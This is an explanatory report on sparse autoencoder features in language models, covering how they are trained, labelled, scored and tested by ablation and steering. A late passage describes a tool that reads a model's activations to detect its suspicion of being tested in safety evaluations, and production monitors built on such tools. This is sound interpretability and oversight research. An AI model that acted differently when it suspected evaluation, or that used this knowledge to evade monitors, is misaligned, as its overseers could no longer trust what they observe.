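# Categories of features found by sparse autoencoders in language models: semantic, syntactic, meta-cognitive and formatting

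## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise, called features. A feature is zero on nearly all text and active only on a narrow range of it, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. One autoencoder may have from sixteen thousand to tens of millions of features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the method's first successes on small language models to late 2023. Within a year, Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4.

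People, or more often other language models, then give the features short names. Most names describe text, such as "plural noun" or "Markdown list". Some describe the model itself, such as "uncertainty" or "refusal", and it is much less obvious what would make these names correct.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.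 Some layers also copy information between tokens, so the vector at the word "bridges" can contain a lot of information about the words before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. They can't be usefully interpreted one at a time, because nothing ties a meaning to any single number. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behavior. Neurons, the individual units inside the layers, can also be hard to interpret, although they look more promising. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

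### Superposition

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Since the angles are not exact, features interfere: when one is on, several others look slightly on. If each feature is rare, clashes are rare too, and the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to interference.

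*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks trained to compress synthetic features into fewer numbers and then recover them, for instance five features into two numbers. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at angles to each other. This required a nonlinear last step that could filter out small amounts of interference; a purely linear network never did it. The researchers were unsure how far the result carries over to large models.

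Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons have mixed meanings either. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common patterns, each followed by its own next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron responds to one pattern, but ln 2 (about 0.7) if it responds to two. So training can favour a neuron with mixed meanings even without superposition.

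### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose that the residual stream at each token really is a sum of a few directions out of a very long list. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the list. It has two halves. The encoder takes the residual stream vector $x$ and computes an activation for every feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from those activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

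$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activation $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is on at this token, and $d_i$, one column of the decoder's weights, is the feature's decoder direction. The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned along with the directions. A feature therefore has two parts, a rule for when it switches on and a direction it adds, and one description may not fit both.

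Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, an L1 sparsity penalty, increases with the total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, as Shu and colleagues point out, the autoencoder could copy its input without separating anything. Neither term refers to meaning, and labels such as "bridge" or "uncertainty" are added only after training.

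Most of the autoencoders in current use belong to one of three variants:

- ReLU autoencoders use the equations above as they stand.
- TopK autoencoders, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models, keep the $K$ largest activations at each token, set the rest to zero, and need no sparsity penalty.
- JumpReLU autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature a learned threshold, pass values above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active features directly.

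### A worked example

In a small example, a model's residual stream has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features. At the token "bridges", the residual stream vector is $x = (3, 1)$. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, $b_{dec}$ is zero, and every feature has an encoder offset of −0.5.

| Toy feature | Decoder direction | Match with $x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
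| "bridge" | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 |
| "plural noun" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| "list item" | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | 0 |

The match is the dot product, so for "list item" it is −0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −2.6. Adding the offset and applying ReLU gives the last column. The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), which is slightly lower than the original (3, 1) in both numbers.

With $\lambda = 1$, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the penalty is 3, for a loss of 3.5. Activations of 3 and 1 would reconstruct $x$ perfectly but give a loss of 4, so training therefore produces the smaller activations. This shrinkage is one reason Gao and colleagues give for dropping the L1 penalty. With no offset and $K = 1$, a TopK autoencoder would keep "bridge" at its full value of 3 and set "plural noun" to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder with thresholds of 0.5 would keep both at their full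 values.

In practice, autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity imperfectly, so a list of their features leaves out a lot that the model uses. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced the original vector in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

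It is also unclear whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for the learned unit and keeps "feature" for concepts the model may itself contain. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are fundamentally made of features. In this report, "feature" always means the learned unit.

### Ablation and steering

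To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change it and watch the output. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ablates features by encoding the vector, zeroing the chosen features, decoding, and adding only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original vector. This preserves everything the autoencoder failed to capture. In the toy model, ablating "bridge" gives (3, 1) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 1). Half a unit of the bridge direction remains because the autoencoder underestimated it. Ablation removes only what the autoencoder attributed to the feature, which may be less than everything the model represented about the subject.

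Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Steering the toy model towards "list item" with $\alpha = 5$ gives (3, 1) + (−3, −4) = (0, −3). Encoding this result gives 1.9 for "list item", but "bridge" and "plural noun" both fall to zero. The toy model's two dimensions exaggerate this side effect, but it can also occur in large models, because their feature directions are not quite perpendicular and the added vectors can be large. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered Google's Gemma 2 2B with values of $\alpha$ around twice the length of the residual stream vector. Adding a vector that large might change the output whatever its direction, so they repeated the steering with ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength, a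 comparison called a random control.

### Output entropy, AUROC and linear probes

Output entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For a question with four options, entropy is about 1.39 nats when the model gives each option a probability of 25%, and about 0.17 when it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, not whether it is wrong, and Patel and colleagues stress that a model can be confidently wrong.

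AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a feature's activation is 0.9 and 0.4 on two wrong answers, and 0.6 and 0.1 on two right ones. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Patel and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.79 when they use just three features from one middle layer to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly.

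A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activity with labelled examples. The common form is $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to predict a model's errors, with inputs that summarise how the model's activity changes from layer to layer. A probe's $w$ is a direction, just as $d_i$ is, but researchers choose the probe's concept before they look for its direction, while they have to work out what an autoencoder's directions mean after it finds them. This makes a probe a natural alternative whenever a feature looks useful as a detector.

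### Public feature sets

Training autoencoders on a large model takes a lot of compute, so many studies use ones that others have released. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 to make *Gemma Scope*, which has over 400 autoencoders and 30 million features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 autoencoders for a single Llama model, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

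| Suite | Language models | Features per autoencoder | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, some layers of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5: 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK |

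Apart from Gemma Scope 2, most of these autoencoders were trained on base models, which have only been trained to predict text. This matters for labels such as "refusal", because refusal is mostly a behavior of chat models. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone look up features from several of these suites, read their labels and the passages that activate them most, and try steering. Its *Gemma Scope 2* page (2025) demonstrates the newest Gemma set.

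### Four categories, and three things a label can mean

Semantic features concern subject matter. The best-known is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Syntactic features concern grammar, such as a feature for plural nouns, and formatting features concern layout, such as a feature for Markdown lists. Meta-cognitive features concern the model's own state or behavior. Ferrando and colleagues found one that activates on names the model cannot recall facts about, such as "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, but not on LeBron James. This report uses these four categories for convenience. Published studies sort features in other ways, and a feature for bullet points in recipes would be both semantic and formatting.

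A person who labels a feature may be making any of three kinds of claim. An input claim describes which text activates the feature. An output claim describes what the feature causes the model to write. A state claim describes the model's condition while the feature is active.

A feature's effect on the output differs from what its activating text suggests more often than one might expect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition but promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Either "business" or "war" alone would be an incomplete label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description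 fits the text that activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 with a feature that activates on the word "primary". They saw no steering effect at low and medium strength, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, steering with a feature for "hair" at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

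Claiming that a feature tracks the model's own state requires a further kind of evidence. For example, a feature labelled "uncertainty" might be active wherever a text contains "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", and steering with it might fill the output with hedges. Both could equally be true of a feature that tracks hesitant characters in novels. If the feature tracks the model's own uncertainty, it should be active when the model's answer is uncertain, including when no word in the text expresses doubt. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

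So the comparison must use a measurement of the model, such as its output entropy or its record of right and wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues did this by sorting names by whether Gemma 2 got at least two facts about them right or none. But a name about which a model can recall nothing is usually also rare or misspelt ("Michael Joordan" activates the feature too), so it takes more work to tell a feature for missing knowledge from a feature for odd-looking names.

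## How features are labelled and how the labels are scored

Most published labels are claims about a feature's input, because labelling usually starts from the text on which the feature is active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised the procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, mostly at EleutherAI, built an open version for sparse autoencoders, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One language model writes a label, another uses it to predict where the feature is active, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

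### From activating text to a label

Paulo and colleagues run the language model on ten million tokens of text, in passages of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. In a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features, 30% were active no more than 200 times on this text and 15% were never active. On a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active.

An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, then reads 40 snippets per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath. For example, one feature was active in snippets about circling back, returning to something and being forced to retreat, and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Because the snippets are short, a feature that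 depends on something several paragraphs earlier will probably get a poor label.

A better explainer model improves labels only up to a point. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as labels written by a person. The choice of examples has a clearer effect. Many pipelines give the explainer only the top-activating examples, which tends to produce short, specific labels. Paulo and colleagues tested such labels on examples from each tenth of the activation range. The labels were good at ruling out text that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the activating text as the activations got weaker. Labels written from examples across the whole range covered more of the activating text, but some were too broad to be informative.

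Earlier evaluations often took their test examples from the top of the activation range as well, so a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" could get an excellent score even if most of the feature's weaker activations were on something else.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced a score called simulation. The judge model reads the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues argue that most of it is wasted because a feature is inactive on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. Two of their scores, detection and fuzzing, use yes-or-no questions instead and need less compute.

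| Score | The judge's task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether a snippet activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the activating ones | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs are for Llama 70B as the judge, and the human ratings cover 81 labels. Detection and fuzzing can give usefully different scores. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" in contracts, but its label is only "the word 'the'". The judge can do well at fuzzing by checking whether the marked word is "the", but the label is nearly useless for detection because almost every snippet contains that word.

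A detection score is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the judge sees ten snippets that activate the feature and ten that do not. It accepts nine of the activating ones and two of the others, which means that it correctly rejects eight. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{9}{10} + \tfrac{8}{10}\right) = 0.85$$

Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.85 is better than chance, but the score depends heavily on where the ten non-activating snippets came from. For example, a feature might be active only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge but have the vague label "bridges". If the non-activating snippets are random text, such as recipes and court rulings, the judge accepts only the ten activating snippets and the label scores 1.0. If they are about the Brooklyn Bridge and Tower Bridge, the judge accepts all twenty and the score falls to 0.5, even though the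 label and the feature haven't changed. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work.

Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets also makes the task look easier than it is. Paulo and colleagues put the activating share of real text at under 0.01% for a typical feature. If the judge in the worked example kept its error rates on a million snippets, 100 of which activate the feature, it would correctly mark 90 as activating and wrongly mark about 200,000 others. A label that scores 0.85 can therefore be a poor guide to where the feature is active in ordinary text.

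One response is to look for hard cases. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose several competing labels for a feature, then test them on prompts designed to tell them apart. On Gemma 2 models, this produced better labels than an explainer wrote in one attempt. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead wrote labels in a small structured language rather than free text. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. The consistency seems most useful for comparing labels across a whole model, where two explainers might otherwise describe the same pattern in different words.

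### Labels from the output side and from the weights

All of these labels describe only the input. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a label predicts which text activates a feature and how easily a label can describe the feature's effect on the output. So some features that look uninterpretable in the usual pipeline may be interpretable with labels that describe their effect on the output.

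The model's weights can show how a feature affects the output, with little compute. After the last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes. In the toy model from the previous section, the "bridge" direction was (1, 0). If the unembedding vector for "span" is (0.9, 0.2) and the one for "recipe" is (−0.3, 0.5), each unit of the feature's activation adds 0.9 to the logit of "span" and −0.3 to that of "recipe".

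Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this projection as one source of labels. It requires no corpus, which saves most of the computation, and the resulting labels are often more abstract than those based on activating text. They scored each label on how well it predicts when the feature is active and how well it predicts the feature's effect on the output. Combining the input and output methods gave the best results on both measures.

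Their pipeline still uses a language model to turn the list of tokens into a description. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dropped that step, and looked at both halves of the feature. They multiply the encoder's weights by the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens would switch the feature on, and the decoder direction by the unembedding to find which output tokens it promotes. Then they test whether the highest-scoring tokens belong together:

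- The top ten tokens should be spelled alike, as "http", "HTTP" and "https" are.
- The model's own vectors for those ten tokens should point in similar directions.
- The scores of the top hundred tokens should be concentrated on a few of them, which Liu and Deng measure with entropy.

A feature passes if it clears a threshold on all three measures. On the output side, an average of 24.01% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on where the thresholds are set, so they don't measure how many features are meaningful. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at that layer half of the features pass each test by construction and at most half can pass all three. The test also concerns tokens rather than subject matter, so a feature that promotes "your" and "yours" passes, as does one that promotes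 the letters "ex".

The pattern across layers is more robust and barely changes with the thresholds. In Gemma 2, the pass rate is high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output-side rate rises from almost zero to over 50% at the last layer, while the input-side rate starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the layers. Early features in Llama apparently mostly recognise tokens, while late ones mostly predict them, so an output-side label for an early Llama feature is usually uninformative.

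In one of two checks on the test, Liu and Deng had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features in each of eight layers per setting, without being shown the test's results. Its judgments agreed with the test at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Because half the features had passed, this means the two agreed on about 91% of features. The check covered only whether the tokens belong together, not whether the feature is important to how the model works.

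The researchers also checked the labels by ablation. They zeroed a passing feature on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a failing feature from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a direction of similar length. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing features. This supports the labels but is not very surprising, because the researchers had selected features whose directions point at particular tokens.

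Features that are hard to label well may still be important to the model. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and Liu and Deng found features that strongly affect which tokens they copy from. Ablating a feature that focuses a head on a few tokens changed attention far more than ablating a matched feature did, with median ratios from 43 to over 2,000. A label based on vocabulary would miss this role, and one based on activating text probably would too.

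### Features that miss text their label covers

A label can accurately describe all of a feature's activating examples and still mislead if the feature stays off on a lot of similar text. This matters for safety uses because a feature labelled "harmful requests" might be active on only a small and rather arbitrary subset of harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples for each feature and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Tian et al. left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not cause a failure. In early experiments, adding an automatically written label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, seemingly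 because many labels were too general.

In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had a label score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of these (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. The true share may be higher, because the researchers had to exclude features that were too rare or needed longer context, which made up 79% of features at this size. Human raters confirmed that the failures were real. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples.

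Sensitivity also falls as autoencoders get wider, but Paulo and colleagues found that wider autoencoders have better label scores. A researcher who chose an autoencoder by label scores alone might therefore get features that are easier to describe but less reliable as detectors.

The best-understood cause is absorption. Suppose that text about mathematics adds (1, 0) to the residual stream and algebra adds a further (0, 1), so that text about algebra gives (1, 1). An autoencoder could represent this with a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. But if the algebra feature's direction is the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can reconstruct (1, 1) with an activation of 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty and uses one active feature instead of two. Training therefore favours a "mathematics" feature that doesn't activate on algebra,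 and its activating examples would not show this gap.

TopK autoencoders have a related problem, because only a fixed number of features can be active at each token. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active. Among features active on 0.5–5% of inputs, which they call rare, average sensitivity in GPT-2 fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as they raised the number of active features from 32 to 128. At 128, features near the cutoff have nearly tied scores, so small changes in wording change which ones are active. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

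Width alone made almost no difference in this experiment. It is unclear how far this conflicts with the findings of Tian and colleagues, who studied much larger autoencoders and used newly written texts instead of paraphrases. Some dropouts are legitimate, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. To reduce dropouts, Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

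### Massive activations

Researchers rarely read every label. They often rank features by how much ablating each one worsens the model's predictions, then study the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models this procedure mostly selects features that arose by chance in one training run.

The cause is that transformers produce a few enormous values in the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first in a text. These values are largely independent of what the text is about, and they can be so large that a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers. An autoencoder has to reconstruct this direction, and it can use either one feature that points exactly along it or several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK training doesn't penalize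 large activations, so it doesn't favor the single feature, and each run finds a different group. Ablating one member of the group breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important.

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dominant direction also distorts measures of reconstruction. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

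To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, adding the L1 penalty that TopK had made unnecessary raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%. In Gemma 2, which many labelling studies use, 87–92% of the top features recurred without any fix. Even after the fix, only 44–68% of all features recur, so a careful label for one of the rest may describe something that a second autoencoder would not contain.

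### Benchmarks and random baselines

Researchers commonly compare whole autoencoders using SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes an automated label score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests. Two of them, which measure the effect of removing selected features, gave worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning both.

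The label score was more repeatable. It averaged 0.839 over five runs on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, and a difference of 0.016 or more is too large to be noise from rerunning the test. But when Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts, the differences between variants were too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Chanin also could not check the label score against a known right answer, because that requires artificial data in which the true features are known, and such data contains no language to label. It is therefore hard to say what a higher score indicates.

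A high label score shows that a feature's activity is predictable from the text, but it isn't evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the features got label scores similar to those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Even an untrained transformer passes along information about which token it is processing, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word "bridge", and the label "the word 'bridge'" will predict that feature's activity very well.

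Scores based on a feature's effects may be more reliable at distinguishing meaningful features and labels from random ones. Paulo and colleagues scored each label by how well it described the change in the model's output caused by intervening on the feature. Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than randomly initialised ones, and real labels scored higher than labels assigned at random.

### Translating activity directly into text

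Some researchers now train a language model to describe another model's activations directly, without using a list of features. *LatentQA* trains a decoder model to answer open-ended questions about these activations, using examples that pair activations with questions and answers. Correct answers for training are hard to get, particularly for anything the text doesn't show.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them. One copy of the model under study turns a residual stream vector into a few paragraphs of text. Another copy, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the vector. Both train to make the reconstruction as close as possible:

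$$L = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $z$ is the text and AR is the reconstructing model. This is an autoencoder that uses language in place of sparse features, so nobody has to write labels afterwards. As with sparse autoencoders, nothing in the loss requires the description to be true, or even readable. To get sensible text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text so far. After this step, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance in the vectors, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The descriptions do not seem to contain a hidden code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

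The tool's output contains many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

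The researchers looked for indirect evidence of one such state, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity mentioned testing more often in safety evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This pattern also appeared in transcripts where the model had written almost nothing about being tested, which is good evidence that the tool detects more than the wording of the transcript. However, two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also triggered the measure. In both, the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations. The tool can evidently confuse a model that suspects a test with one that is reading about tests, and feature labels have the same ambiguity.

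Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3. The team changed direction partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

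## Testing a label by changing the feature

A label can predict when a feature is active without describing what the feature does. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model answers with a bulleted list. The feature might cause the list, or the user's request for a list might activate the feature while other parts of the model produce the bullets. In ordinary conversations the request and the list nearly always occur together, so the feature's activations fit both explanations equally well. Researchers can test which explanation is right by changing the feature and checking whether the list changes.

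### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, tests whether the model needs that feature. If the model stops writing lists when the feature is ablated, it needed the feature on those prompts. This doesn't show what the feature contributes, since a model also needs line breaks to write a list, and ablating a line-break feature would have a similar effect. If the output doesn't change, the feature may still be involved, because other features can carry the same information and compensate.

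Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient to cause a behavior. If adding the feature's direction makes the model write lists that nobody asked for, the direction can produce lists. But steering often pushes the residual stream further than ordinary text does, so the model may not normally use the feature this way.

A random control tests specificity by applying the same intervention to other features, which should have less effect. The comparison is fair only if those features are about as active and change the vector by a similar amount, which is why Liu and Deng used matched features in their ablation check. Even well-matched features rule out only general damage as the explanation. A "bulleted list" feature could easily have a larger effect than random features while promoting short lines of any kind, and only a comparison with other layout features would reveal this.

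These tests mostly provide evidence about output claims. To support a state claim, the intervention would also have to change a measurement of the model, such as output entropy, preferably on questions whose answer format doesn't allow hedging.

### Ablating a set of features

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of necessity. In one task, the prompt sets up arbitrary rules, for example that a list containing both "produce" and "smell" gets the answer "find". Gemma 2 2B then gets a new list with those two words among others and has to answer "find". General knowledge doesn't help, so the model must use the examples in the prompt.

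The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. They looked for features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of these prompts, across nearly all rule sets. Requiring activity across rule sets excluded features tied to particular words. Nine features in a TopK autoencoder qualified. Ablating all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random draws.

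The size of the effect depends on the autoencoder, even with the same model, layer and task:

| Autoencoder | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Accuracy with matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka (a TopK variant with nested feature sets) | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |

One possible reason is that the ReLU autoencoder spreads the same information over features that didn't meet the 90% rule.

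The experiment shows that the model needed the set of nine features, but it doesn't show that the model needed each one or that the features are specific to this task. Four of the nine are also among the five TopK features that Hoang and colleagues selected for a copying task, so these four may do something that many tasks require, such as retrieving an earlier part of the prompt.

Hoang and colleagues then removed features one at a time in many different contexts and recorded how the logits changed. If a feature had a fixed effect, the changes would point in roughly the same direction. They did so in only three of 239 cases for features from the in-context tasks, and most of the others had no structure that the analysis could identify. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so there may be no list of tokens that describes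 its output. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had more regular effects, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction. A feature can therefore be necessary for a behavior but useless for steering the model towards it.

### Necessity across layers and autoencoders

Necessity is easier to test when a feature's label is hardly in doubt. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. They ablated these features in seven combinations of model and autoencoder, and compared the results with ablating random features of similar activation strength. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, ablating the single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the random ones.

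Many of these effects are statistically clear but small. Features for content nouns lowered the logit by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of them changed it by more than 0.1. The average for numbers and digits was 0.522.

The effect also depends on depth. With Gemma Scope autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But ablating early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as ablating late features did. A test that measures only the final logit would miss most of this disruption.

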